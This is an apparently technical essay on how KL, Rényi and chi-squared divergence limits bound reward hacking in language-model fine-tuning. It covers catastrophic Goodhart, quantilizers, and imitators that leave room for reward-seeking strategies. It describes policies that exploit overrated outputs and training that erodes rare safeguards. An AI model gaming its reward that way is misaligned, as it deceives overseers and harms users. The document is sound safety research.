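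Max-divergence does so well here because best-of-n never gives any output a density ratio above n. Other policies can have a few enormous ratios, and KL can then give the tighter bound. For example, Kwa and colleagues' high-scoring token string has a probability of about e⁻¹³⁴⁰ under Llama 2-chat. Suppose a policy produces this string once in 10,000 outputs and otherwise copies the original model. Its max-divergence is about 1,331 nats and its order-2 divergence about 1,322, both too large to give a useful bound on any event that a safety team would name. Its KL divergence is only 0.13 nats, which still guarantees that an event with a one-in-a-million probability under the original model has a probability below about 1.5% under the policy.

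Enforcing a budget at a higher order would exclude this policy from the start. But if the policy already exists and has to be assessed, a single harmless string can make the higher-order certificates useless. Dupuis and colleagues therefore compute the bound at every order α above 1 and take the lowest, using a definition of the divergence with an extra factor of 1/α. For best-of-16, the lowest bound occurs at extremely high orders, where it is practically the max-divergence bound. In general, they regard the max-divergence bound as much cruder, because it depends only on the largest density ratio, wherever that ratio occurs.

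### A limit that all orders share

If a policy produces only outputs in E and keeps their relative probabilities from the reference model, every output it produces has the same density ratio, 1/q. All power means of a constant are equal, so the Rényi divergence is ln(1/q) at every order, including order 1, which is KL. Van Erven and Harremoës give this as their opening example and prove that the divergence is the same at every order only for policies of this kind, which restrict the reference model to some event and rescale it.

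A common procedure, which Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat, produces such policies. It samples from the reference model until an output reaches a chosen reward. If a share w of the reference model's outputs reaches that reward, the procedure takes 1/w samples on average, and the resulting policy has a KL divergence of exactly ln(1/w). By the argument above, its Rényi divergence of every higher order is also ln(1/w). If one output in a million reaches the reward, all of these divergences are 13.8 nats.

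A budget of R, at any order, therefore cannot limit an event whose base probability is e^(−R) or more, because a policy can produce only that event and stay within the budget. For rarer events, the limit depends on the order, and the size of this effect depends on the share of outputs moved to the event. The table gives the smallest divergence, in nats, that raises a one-in-a-billion event to various new probabilities.

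| New probability p | KL | Order 2 | Max-divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.000006 | 0.001 | 6.9 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.013 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 9.7 | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| 100% | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.7 |

Max-divergence is about 1,000 times the KL divergence when the event makes up a thousandth of the policy's outputs, about twice the KL divergence when it makes up half of them, and equal to it when it makes up all of them. A higher Rényi order therefore helps against a failure that is still uncommon but far more common than before, and has no advantage over KL against a policy that has switched entirely to the bad behaviour.

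The choice of order matters for long replies, where total divergence easily reaches tens of nats. Cohen and colleagues set typical budgets of 10 and 20 nats for whole conversations. With 10 nats and q = 10⁻⁹, the certified limit on the event's probability is 52% under KL, 0.47% at order 2 and 0.0022% under max-divergence. With 20 nats, the limits are 97%, 70% and 49%. A reply of 1,500 tokens at 0.02 nats per token uses 30 nats, and no order then protects against an event with a base probability of one in ten trillion or more.

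Dupuis and colleagues conclude that if a policy's known KL divergence exceeds ln(1/q), their upper bound on p is 1 for every order, because the higher-order divergences are at least as large as the KL divergence. For any event with q = 10⁻⁹, ln(1/q) is about 20.7, so a measured KL divergence of 30 nats rules out a useful certificate of this type.

The same argument applies to removing rare outputs. A policy that never produces E but is otherwise unchanged is the reference model conditioned on outputs outside E, so its divergence from the reference has the same small value at every order as under KL. Raising the order therefore doesn't help preserve a rare safeguard, such as questioning a destructive command in one session in 10,000.

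Preventing removal takes a limit on the divergence in the opposite direction, with the reference model as the first argument. Mironov's definition applies in both directions and therefore also gives a lower limit:

p ≥ e^(−R) × q^(α/(α−1))

For a behaviour with q = 10⁻⁴, a max-divergence budget of 1 nat keeps its probability above 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. The same budget on the order-2 Rényi divergence guarantees only 3.7 × 10⁻⁹, which would leave very little of the safeguard.

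### Adding up over tokens

A language model writes one token at a time, so limiting the divergence over a whole reply requires knowing how the per-token divergences combine. By the chain rule, the KL divergence over a whole reply is the sum of the per-token KL divergences, each averaged over the prefixes that the policy produces.

For higher orders, this averaging fails. With two tokens, the quantity inside the logarithm is

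average over first tokens from Q of [(first ratio)^α × average over second tokens from Q of (second ratio)^α]

where each ratio is the policy's probability for that token divided by the reference model's. The second average depends on the first token, so in general the expression does not split into two factors. But suppose that the divergence at the second token is at most r₂ after every possible first token. The inner average is then never more than e^((α−1)r₂), which can move outside the brackets. If the divergence at the first token is at most r₁, the total is at most r₁ + r₂. Mironov proves this for Rényi divergences, and repeating the step covers a reply of any length. Max-divergence obeys the same rule for a simpler reason, since the density ratio of a reply is the product of its tokens' ratios.

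The phrase "after every possible first token" is essential. Suppose that both models open a reply with the same unusual phrase once in 1,000 outputs. After this phrase, the reference model writes a harmful continuation once in a million times, and the policy always writes it. The two models are otherwise identical. The probability of the harmful reply has risen from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The order-2 divergence after the phrase is 13.8 nats, but its average over the policy's outputs is only 0.0138 nats. The order-2 divergence of the whole reply is 6.9 nats, 500 times the average. A developer who averaged order-2 divergences the way training code averages KL would miss nearly all of the divergence.

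A Rényi or max-divergence budget for a whole reply therefore calls for limits that hold at every prefix, including those nobody has sampled. A penalty on training outputs cannot guarantee this, so a developer would have to enforce the limits during generation. The limits are also tight. Splitting a max-divergence budget of 10 nats equally across 500 tokens gives 0.02 nats per token, so no token can become more than about 2% more likely. Even then, the per-token limits add up to 10 nats, which allows a reply's probability to grow 22,026-fold and could raise a one-in-a-million event to 2.2%.

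Simple addition is often far too pessimistic, however. Suppose that no token's probability may rise or fall by more than a factor of e^ε at any prefix. Mironov proves that after n tokens

p ≤ q × exp(2ε√(n·ln(1/q)))

provided that ln(1/q) is at least nε². With 500 tokens, ε = 0.02 and q = 10⁻⁶, the event can grow at most about 28-fold, to 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. This is nearly 800 times lower than the limit from simple addition.

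The improvement comes from probabilities having to sum to 1. If some tokens become more likely, others must become less likely. When no token's probability may fall by more than 2%, only tokens holding about half of the probability at any position can rise by the full 2%. A reply gains the full 10 nats only if all 500 of its tokens rise by that much. Under the reference model, such replies have a combined probability of around 10⁻¹⁵³, so they cannot make up much of a one-in-a-million event.

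Mironov calculated limits for two standard privacy mechanisms that add noise to an answer, each repeated up to 250 times, and for events with base probabilities of 10⁻⁶, 10⁻³ and 10%. Simple addition was very pessimistic in all but a few settings. The tightest limits came from adding up the mechanism's actual Rényi divergences across repetitions, at each of many orders, and choosing the best order for the event. The general formula above gave weaker limits because it uses only the largest change allowed at each step.

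Equal limits at every token also suit language models poorly because most of the total allowance would go unused while the few important positions had too little. In the Qwen Pilot Team's comparisons, reasoning training left more than 83% of token positions almost unchanged. The classical theorem lets each step depend on earlier outputs but requires each step's limit to be fixed in advance. *Individual Privacy Accounting via a Renyi Filter* (2020) proves that the limits may also depend on earlier outputs, as long as their running sum stays within a fixed budget. A system that generates text under this rule could use none of the budget on most tokens and several nats on a few. It would have to track the sum for each reply as it writes it, and stop departing from the reference model once the budget has run out.

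## What optimisation does under each penalty

Optimisation moves probability towards outputs with high reward, so whether a rare event's probability approaches its certified limit depends on the reward. Each kind of penalty has a formula for the policy that best balances reward and divergence. These formulas differ most in how they treat very rare outputs with very high rewards.

### Exponential and power-law reweighting

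For the KL penalty, the formula takes a few lines of algebra. Let r(y) be the reward of output y, β the penalty coefficient, and Z the average of exp(r(y)/β) under the reference model. Define a new distribution

P*(y) = Q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Substituting this into the definition of KL gives, for every policy P,

average reward under P − β · KL(P||Q) = β ln Z − β · KL(P||P*)

The term β ln Z doesn't depend on P, and the last term is at most zero, with equality only when P equals P*. The best policy is therefore P*, the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward and then rescaled to sum to one. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats this as a Bayesian update, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. It also notes that the network may not be able to represent P*, in which case training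 can only approximate it.

Under this formula, each increase of β in reward multiplies an output's relative probability by e, or about 2.7. A type of output with base probability q therefore makes up about half of the policy's outputs once its reward exceeds that of ordinary outputs by β ln(1/q). For a one-in-a-million type of output, the required gap is 13.8β, or about 1.4 points of reward when β = 0.1.

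Zhang and colleagues solve the corresponding problem for a Rényi budget of order α above 1. Write ρ(y) for the density ratio P(y)/Q(y). The task is to choose ρ so that the average of r·ρ under Q is as large as possible, while the average of ρ is 1 and the average of ρ^α stays within the limit that the budget sets. Lagrange's method turns the two constraints into prices, t and λ, and the problem then separates into one small problem per output: maximise

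(r(y) − t) · ρ(y) − λ · ρ(y)^α

If the reward is at or below t, the best ratio is zero. If it is above t, setting the derivative to zero gives a ratio proportional to (r(y) − t)^(1/(α−1)). The optimal policy is therefore

P(y) ∝ Q(y) × (r(y) − t)₊^(1/(α−1))

where the subscript + means that negative values count as zero. The budget determines the threshold t. If the budget is large enough to move all of the probability to the highest-scoring outputs, the best policy produces only those.

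At order 2 the ratio grows linearly with the reward above the threshold, and at order 3 with its square root. As the order approaches 1, the exponent increases and the ratio approaches the exponential in the KL formula. As the order tends to infinity, the exponent tends to zero, so the ratio becomes the same for all outputs above the threshold.

Extreme rewards have less influence than under exponential reweighting because a power grows more slowly than an exponential. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the truncation, but the truncation removes outputs with low rewards. Its drawback is that a rare safeguard scoring below the threshold gets zero probability under the optimal policy, whereas exponential reweighting always leaves it some.

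### Three kinds of output

Suppose a reference model has three kinds of output for some prompt. Ordinary answers have a reward of 0 and a probability of about 0.9. Good answers have a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1. An exploit, which the reward model wrongly scores highly, has a reward of 12 and a probability of one in a million.

With a KL penalty and β = 1, the formula multiplies the probability of good answers by e and that of the exploit by e¹², or about 163,000. The weights are then 0.900, 0.272 and 0.163, which normalise to 67% ordinary answers, 20% good answers and 12% exploits. Training has doubled the share of good answers and made the exploit about 122,000 times more common. The KL divergence is 1.38 nats.

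A chi-squared penalty with a coefficient of 0.5 gives a ratio of r − t, wherever that is positive. The ratios must average 1, so t is −0.9. An ordinary answer then has a ratio of 0.9, a good one 1.9 and the exploit 12.9. Good answers make up 19% of the output, almost as many as under KL, but the exploit's probability is only 1.3 × 10⁻⁵.

If the exploit's reward rises to 30, exploits make up all but about one in nine million outputs under the KL penalty. Exploits still dominate if a Rényi divergence replaces KL and the coefficient stays at 1. Moving all of the probability to the exploit gives a divergence of 13.8 nats at every order, so the reward minus the penalty is 16.2. No policy that leaves the exploit rare comes close to that.

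The chi-squared penalty still keeps the exploit rare, with a probability of 3.1 × 10⁻⁵. Chi-squared has no logarithm to shrink large values, so moving all probability to the exploit gives a divergence of 999,999 and a penalty of about 500,000. But the exploit's probability grows in proportion to its reward, reaching 0.1% at a reward of 1,000, 10% at 100,000 and almost 100% at a million, where this penalty fails too.

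A fixed coefficient therefore does not cap the exploit's probability p, because a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty on any finite divergence. An enforced budget limits p even when the reward is large. Mroueh gives the optimal policy under a KL budget, which has the same exponential form as under the penalty, but with β replaced by a number λ chosen so that the divergence equals the budget. If the exploit's reward rises, so does λ. The table compares the two approaches, with each budget set to the divergence that the matching penalty produced when the exploit was worth 12.

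| Exploit's reward | KL penalty, β = 1 | KL budget, 1.38 nats | Chi-squared penalty, 0.5 | Chi-squared budget, 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12% | 12% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 30 | 99.99999% | 12.7% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 12.7% | 0.1% | 0.03% |
| 1,000,000 | about 100% | 12.7% | 99.9999% | 0.03% |

The caps of 12.7% and 0.03% are the exact certificates for these budgets. But a budget does not ensure that training is useful. When the exploit has a reward of a million, optimisation uses nearly all of the allowed divergence to make it more common. Good answers then stay at 10%, their share in the reference model, under the chi-squared budget and fall to 8.7% under the KL budget.

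Mroueh limits the average divergence over prompts, with one value of λ for all of them, so the limit does not enforce these caps on each prompt.

Actual training may stop well short of these optimal policies. A run that samples 100,000 outputs for the prompt has only about a 10% chance of producing the exploit even once, and it cannot reinforce an output it never samples. The logarithmic Rényi penalty can also create a second, local optimum where the exploit is rare. At order 2, with a coefficient of 1 and an exploit worth 30, the exploit has a probability of only 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ at this optimum. The penalised reward there is 0.12, compared with 16.2 when every output is an exploit. A policy that gradually shifts probability to the exploit must pass through a region where the penalised reward falls to about −6. Training in small steps could therefore remain at the safe optimum indefinitely, although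 the penalty does not rule out the other. Zhang and colleagues used a logarithmic penalty with a fixed coefficient in their training runs, while their theorems concern enforced budgets.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

The exploit in the example has a fixed reward. Kwa and colleagues study rewards that have no upper limit and are heavy-tailed under the reference model. They split the proxy reward into an output's true utility and an error, and prove that in this case a policy can reach unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in utility. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

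The argument starts from the assumption that the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite average. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c. Raise the total probability of all outputs with a reward above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities, and shrink everything else slightly to make room. Each of these outputs is worth more than t, so together they add roughly c/t × t = c or more to the average reward. The KL divergence is at most about

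(c/t) × ln(1/Q(reward above t))

Suppose a policy samples from the base model, except that with probability c/t it samples only from outputs whose reward is at least t. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most (c/t) log(1/p), where p is the base model's probability of producing such an output. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so this bound shrinks to zero as t rises. The high-reward samples still contribute at least c to the average reward. Since c can be any number, no KL budget above zero limits the average reward.

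For example, suppose that a reward exceeds t with probability t⁻³, and that c = 10. With t = 1,000, the construction raises the probability of exceeding t from one in a billion to 1%, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it raises that probability from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, with a KL divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The average reward rises by about 15 in both cases. For a light-tailed reward that exceeds t with probability e^(−t), the KL divergence would be about 10 nats at either threshold.

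The KL penalty has the same weakness as the KL budget when rewards are heavy-tailed. The average of exp(r/β) is then infinite for every β, so the exponential formula for the optimal policy cannot be normalised. No optimal policy exists, because the penalised reward can grow without limit.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of the same failure that resembles best-of-n. A selector takes the highest-reward sample of n with probability ε, and a random sample otherwise. Suppose a reward exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), so the average reward is 2. By direct calculation, taking the best of a million samples 7% of the time raises the average to about 17, with a KL divergence of at most 0.74 nats. Taking the best of a trillion samples 3.6% of the time raises it to about 31, with the divergence still below 1 nat.

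To turn a distribution of rewards into a language model, Kwa and colleagues multiply the probability of each complete text by a factor that depends only on its reward, then compute the next-token probabilities that produce the resulting distribution of texts. By the chain rule, the KL divergence is the same for texts as for rewards. The proof assumes that each step only adds a token to the text and that the reward depends only on the finished text. An agent that receives unpredictable replies from tools does not satisfy these assumptions.

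The claim about utility needs a separate premise, that the true utility is light-tailed under the reference model. A small KL divergence then keeps average utility close to its original value, so optimisation achieves no more than leaving the model alone, which is what "catastrophic" means here. But the premise is doubtful for the outputs that concern a safety team. If a few outputs are so harmful that utility has a heavy negative tail, the same construction can lower average utility without limit while the KL divergence goes to zero.

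When rewards are light-tailed, bounding the KL divergence limits the gain in average reward, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. Mroueh shows that for rewards whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, the gain is at most √(2σ²K), where K is the KL divergence and σ measures the spread of the rewards. With σ = 1 and K = 0.01 nats, the average can rise by at most about 0.14.

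Kwa and colleagues also prove a more optimistic result. If error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's average utility grows without limit as the KL penalty is weakened towards zero. They think the independence assumption fails for real reward models, and warn that the obvious ways of relaxing it make the result false. For example, suppose utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 on outputs with utility between −1 and 1, and zero on the rest. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet the outputs with the highest proxy rewards almost all have utility of at most 1, so selecting harder soon stops improving the model.

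Limiting the density ratio does not restore usefulness either. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only the outputs whose proxy reward, the sum of utility and error, exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the selected outputs returns to that of the reference model as the threshold rises. An extremely high proxy reward then almost always comes from an extreme error, which carries no information about the output's utility.

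Whether rewards are heavy-tailed is an empirical question, and Kwa and colleagues found evidence against it. They tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the smaller model's rewards looked roughly normal and Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, Starling's rewards looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring token strings also found nothing extreme. Using the best string 1% of the time would produce the 13.35 nats of KL divergence mentioned earlier but raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

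These tests cannot establish whether the reward has a heavy tail among rare outputs. Sixteen thousand samples contain almost no information about events with a probability of one in a million, and the researchers could search only a minute part of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings. A light tail also does not protect against a particular exploit. In the three-output example, the reward never exceeds 12, so it has no heavy tail, yet optimisation under the KL penalty still raised the exploit's probability to 12%. The light-tailed theorems limit average reward, while the probability of a given rare event depends on its own reward and base probability.

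It is also uncertain whether training would find the policies in the proof. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence would both grow under a fixed penalty, which might allow real improvement. They are more pessimistic about capping KL divergence, because a policy can then gain reward by making its exploits more extreme and stay within the cap by either exploiting less often or giving up some quality elsewhere. Once exploits bring in most of the reward, giving up quality loses less of it. The falling share of good answers under the KL budget in the table is a small example of this.

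A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but it may be the wrong reward. If developers clip the profits of a stock-trading agent to a fixed range, they remove its incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

### What a Rényi budget guarantees about reward

Zhang and colleagues show that a fixed Rényi budget can limit the average reward even when the tails are heavy. They assume that the rewards are sub-Weibull under the reference model, which means that for some scale s and tail parameter θ,

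probability that a reward differs from the average by x or more ≤ 2 exp(−(x/s)^θ)

At θ = 2 the tails are like those of a normal distribution, at θ = 1 they are exponential, and below 1 they are heavy. If the Rényi divergence of order α is at most R, then

rise in average reward ≤ C · (2^(1/θ) · (R + c)^(1/θ) + 2)

where C measures the scale of the rewards and c is a constant that depends on α and θ. With θ = ½, the bound grows with the square of the budget. This is steep, but under KL the same rewards have no bound at any positive budget. Best-of-n is also safe from unlimited growth under this assumption, because its average reward grows at most roughly as (ln n)^(1/θ).

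The theorem rules out infinite reward but is loose for small budgets. Even at R = 0, when the policy is identical to the reference model, it still allows a rise of at least 2C. At order 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a simpler bound that does shrink to zero:

rise in average reward ≤ standard deviation of the reward under Q × √(chi-squared divergence)

This bound requires only a finite variance. The rewards with tail probability t⁻³ have a standard deviation of about 0.87, so an order-2 budget of 1 nat limits the rise in their mean to about 1.1. The theorem does not cover these rewards because they are not sub-Weibull for any θ, since t⁻³ eventually exceeds every function of the form exp(−(t/s)^θ).

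The sub-Weibull assumption matters more at low orders. Applying Kwa's construction to the t⁻³ tail gives a Rényi divergence that goes to zero for every order below 1.5, while the reward gained stays the same. Switching from KL to a Rényi penalty of order 1.2 would therefore not prevent catastrophic Goodhart with such rewards. Hölder's inequality gives a finite limit on the reward gained at order α if the reward has a finite moment of order α/(α − 1). That requires a finite variance at order 2 and a finite eleventh moment at order 1.1.

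These bounds all limit how much the average proxy reward can grow, but they do not ensure that the increase reflects better answers. They also do not limit the probability of a particular rare output. To bound that probability, a developer still needs the certificate for the same budget.

### Quantilizers

The idea of limiting how far an optimiser can amplify an action is older than reinforcement learning on language models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) presents Jessica Taylor's proposal for agents that optimise only to a limited degree. The abstract gives the example of an agent told to make money on the stock market, which it does without regard for whether it accidentally causes a crash.

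Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, ranks the actions of a base distribution by score and samples from the top share w in proportion to their base probabilities. Each of those actions becomes 1/w times as likely as before, and all others get probability zero. The max-divergence is therefore ln(1/w), and the average of any non-negative harm is at most 1/w times its average under the base distribution. This bound holds even if the score is unrelated to the harm.

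In the three-output example, a quantilizer with w = 10% produces good answers 99.999% of the time and the exploit once in 100,000 outputs. These figures are the same whether the exploit's reward is 12, 30 or a million, because only the ranking of the rewards matters. They do depend on a sensible choice of w. At w = 50%, only 20% of outputs are good answers, and at w = one in a million, every output is the exploit.

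The guarantee is useful only if the base distribution rarely causes harm. *When to use quantilization* defends this assumption by arguing that teachers may leave some failures out of the reward function, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. The argument is reasonable when the base distribution consists of human behaviour. But a language model's distribution also includes behaviour that no teacher demonstrated, and the probability of that behaviour is much harder to judge.

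In a short note, *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective*, Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2016) connects quantilizers with KL. She considers an agent that maximises a score minus a coefficient times the Rényi divergence from a base distribution. At order 1 the result is exponential reweighting, and at infinite order it is a quantilizer. Orders in between give a compromise, but she points out that at any finite order the agent may still make some actions far more likely than the base distribution does.

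Because this objective uses a penalty, the score also determines the quantilizer's share w. In the three-output example with a penalty coefficient of 1, the best policy at infinite order is the unchanged reference model when the exploit's reward is 12, but a policy that produces only exploits when the reward is 30. The switch happens at a reward of about 13.9. A quantilizer reliably limits the exploit only if the developer fixes w in advance, which amounts to setting a max-divergence budget.

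jessicata also raises an objection that applies to every measure of drift. Suppose that an AI can solve Sudoku puzzles, but not in the way a human would. Its imitation of a human then rarely produces a correct solution. A quantilizer based on that imitation will rarely solve the puzzle either, unless the penalty is very weak. A finite order may let the agent solve it, but only by making some solutions far more likely than the imitation does, which removes the assurance that it works as a human would. No limit on density ratios can distinguish a rare correct solution from an equally rare exploit.

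### Reference models that allow too much

Quantilizers and divergence budgets depend on the reference model giving unwanted behaviour a low probability. Cohen and colleagues argue that a model trained to imitate people might not give such behaviour a low probability, however trustworthy those people are. Their argument involves three distributions: the trusted people's behaviour T, the reference model Q that imitates it, and the policy P.

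Imitation training makes KL(T||Q) small, so Q gives enough probability to whatever the people do. It does much less to stop Q from giving some probability to things they would never do. Suppose the people never take a certain action, the imitator takes it once in 1,000 times but otherwise matches them, and the policy copies the imitator exactly. KL(T||Q) is then 0.001 nats and KL(P||Q) is zero, but KL(P||T) is infinite. KL(T||Q) and KL(P||Q) can therefore both be small when KL(P||T) is not, because KL does not satisfy the triangle inequality.

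Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of the people's behaviour, each written as a program, and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. For every program in this mixture, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then pursues the reward as well as possible. The second program is D bits longer, where D covers the bits needed to describe the reward, recognise the event and specify a number used in the search for a good strategy, plus a small constant.

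Since the two programs have made the same predictions so far, past data cannot change their relative weight. Reward-seeking programs therefore keep at least 2^(−D) of the total weight. When the new event occurs, the imitator gives every course of action at least 2^(−D) times the probability that the reward-seeking strategy gives it. A policy can switch to that strategy with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most D bits, or about 0.69 × D nats.

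The same reasoning limits every density ratio to 2^D, so the strategy's max-divergence is also at most 0.69 × D nats. Replacing KL with a higher-order Rényi divergence would therefore not exclude the strategy. If D were 100 bits, a budget of 69 nats would allow it at every order. An agent that drifts by 0.02 nats per token reaches 69 nats in about 3,500 tokens, and the theorem's budget covers the agent's whole lifetime.

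More training data helps very little. It makes simple events less likely to be new, so an agent may need a longer description to find a new one. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite having enormous datasets.

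The idealised imitator cannot be computed, and the theorem does not give a value of D for any real language model. Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to show the failure exactly as they describe it. Their experiment with a simulated teacher supports one part of the argument, since Mixtral assigned repeated empty messages enough probability for the trained agent to exploit them. The experiment does not show that a language model assigns comparable probability to complex and dangerous plans.

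They propose keeping the KL limit but changing the reference model to an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure what a person would do, so it does not have to give probability to actions merely because it cannot rule them out. They show that regularising to this imitator would avoid the problem in theory, but the imitator too is intractable without approximation, and in 2024 they had no way to test it.

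## Experiments comparing other penalties with KL

According to the formulas for optimal policies, a KL penalty will fail when a few outputs have extreme rewards. Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction by training the same small language model with a KL penalty and with Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10.

### Training with stretched rewards

The policy was an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B. A smaller reward model, trained on a public dataset of human preferences, supplied the proxy reward. A stronger one supplied the gold reward, which was not used in training.

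The researchers used the algorithm Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), with the policy writing a group of four completions of up to 128 tokens for each prompt. GRPO makes completions with rewards above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. In its standard form, it divides each reward's difference from that average by the group's standard deviation.

Common reward models tend to give light-tailed scores, so Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails artificially. They rescaled the proxy reward, raised its absolute value to a power of 1, 6, 8 or 10, and restored the sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but changes the gaps between their rewards. At power 8, a reward of 3 becomes 6,561 and a reward of 0.5 becomes 0.004. For each power, they tried every order from 1 (KL) to 10 with a coefficient of 1. They trained for up to 1,500 steps and tested the policy on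 128 held-out prompts every ten steps.

Under KL with stretched rewards, the gold reward rose and then collapsed, while the proxy reward generally kept rising. Under orders 2 to 10, the gold reward typically rose and then levelled off. The two rewards separated clearly under KL only when the power was above 1, so these runs give little reason to expect a collapse with the reward model's ordinary scores.

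The fixed coefficient makes the comparison hard to interpret. Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, so a coefficient of 1 penalises any given policy at least as much at order 10 as under KL. The higher-order runs may have avoided the collapse because they optimised less. A KL run with a larger coefficient, or one that stopped at its peak, might have done just as well.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward is a fairer test because it doesn't depend on how each order measures drift. Under KL, gold reward eventually fell as proxy reward rose, while at higher orders it kept rising over the range the runs covered. This favours the higher orders only if their runs reached the proxy rewards at which gold reward had begun to fall under KL.

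The theory of Rényi budgets does not explain the result either, because these runs penalised the divergence instead of capping it, and a large enough reward can outweigh a penalty of any order. A policy that always wrote the same 128-token completion, with a typical token probability of 37% under the reference model, would have a divergence of about 128 nats, far below a stretched reward of 6,561. The best policy would therefore be extreme in every run, so the difference between the runs must come from how training proceeds.

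GRPO's standard form also limits the influence of extreme rewards. In a group of four, no reward can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. Suppose the four rewards are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2. GRPO scores them as −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Stretching the rewards by raising them to the eighth power changes the scores to −0.7, −0.6, −0.4 and 1.7, so training discourages the second-best answer. If the runs used this form, the stretching changed how training treated ordinary answers as well as exceptional ones.

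The appendix describes an estimate on 16 prompts for evaluation, but gives no formula for the Rényi penalty in the training loss. The penalty may therefore have been the divergence in the theorems or some per-token substitute. The difference matters because a higher-order divergence over a whole reply is not a sum of average per-token divergences.

The runs measured average reward, which can stay stable while a rare output becomes many times more likely. With one completion for each of the 128 test prompts, an output with a probability of one in 1,000 has only a 12% chance of appearing. Even if training had made that output a thousand times more likely, the average gold reward would hardly change.

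Zhang and colleagues also added heavy-tailed random noise to the reward. The gold reward again rose and levelled off, but the appendix reports only orders 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for this test and no KL run for comparison. The noise averages zero for every output, so a policy cannot gain reward from it on average. A policy can gain reward from an exploit because the reward model overrates it every time.

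A second experiment was closer to that situation. The researchers trained a policy to exploit real weaknesses in an 8-billion-parameter reward model, which gave very high scores to some nonsensical text. A separate reward model supplied the gold reward. Under KL, the gold reward rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. Under orders 2 and 4, both rewards rose and then tended to level off, and extreme proxy rewards were less pronounced, especially at order 4. This is better evidence than the experiment with stretched rewards because the researchers didn't create the heavy tail artificially. But they again set the coefficient to 1 for every order, and the outcome they measured was again average reward.

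### Chi-squared preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from a fixed set of answer pairs in which people have marked the better answer. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy has a density ratio P/Q proportional to exp(reward/β), so the reward equals β ln(P/Q) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until differences in β ln(P/Q) predict which answers people preferred, so it needs no separate reward model.

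Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, change one line of this method. They replace ln(P/Q) with

P/Q + ln(P/Q)

At a density ratio of 1,000, the original expression is 6.9 and the new one is 1,006.9, so a given difference in reward corresponds to a much smaller increase in probability. The new expression comes from a penalty that adds KL to half the chi-squared divergence. The KL part is needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce an answer's probability to zero, which makes it impossible to recover the reward from the policy. Huang and colleagues call the method χPO and limit the differences in the new expression so that very large density ratios cannot dominate training.

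They chose chi-squared because it limits how far a reward model's errors can grow when the policy changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under P ≤ √(1 + chi-squared) × root-mean-square error under Q

Suppose that a reward model overrates a one-in-a-million type of answer by 100 points and is otherwise exact. Its root-mean-square error under the reference model is 0.1. If a policy gives this type of answer 1% of the time, the average error is 1, ten times as large. The KL divergence can be as low as 0.08 nats, but chi-squared is then about 100, and the inequality limits the average error to 1.005, very close to its actual value.

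Their main guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy P′:

true reward of P′ − true reward of the trained policy ≤ constant × √(C · ln(N/δ) / n)

n is the number of answer pairs, N is the number of policies that training could produce, and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The coverage coefficient C is the density ratio of P′ to the reference model, averaged over outputs from P′. It equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of P′ from the reference model. If C is small, the data contain enough examples of what P′ does, and χPO can perform nearly as well as P′. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst coverage of any policy that training could produce, including bad ones.

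The guarantee assumes that the model can represent the optimal policy, and its constant grows exponentially with the range of rewards. For rewards between 0 and 5, the constant includes a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The best β also depends on C, which the developer doesn't know in advance. The theorem is therefore more useful for understanding how the required data grow with C than for estimating how many pairs a real project needs.

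Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers. In a version with 1,000 answer pairs, the reference model gives a decent answer half the time and a useless one 49.9% of the time. The other two answers, one excellent and one useless, have a probability of 0.05% each. The chance that neither appears in the data is about 13.5%, and training could then treat the rare useless answer as the excellent one.

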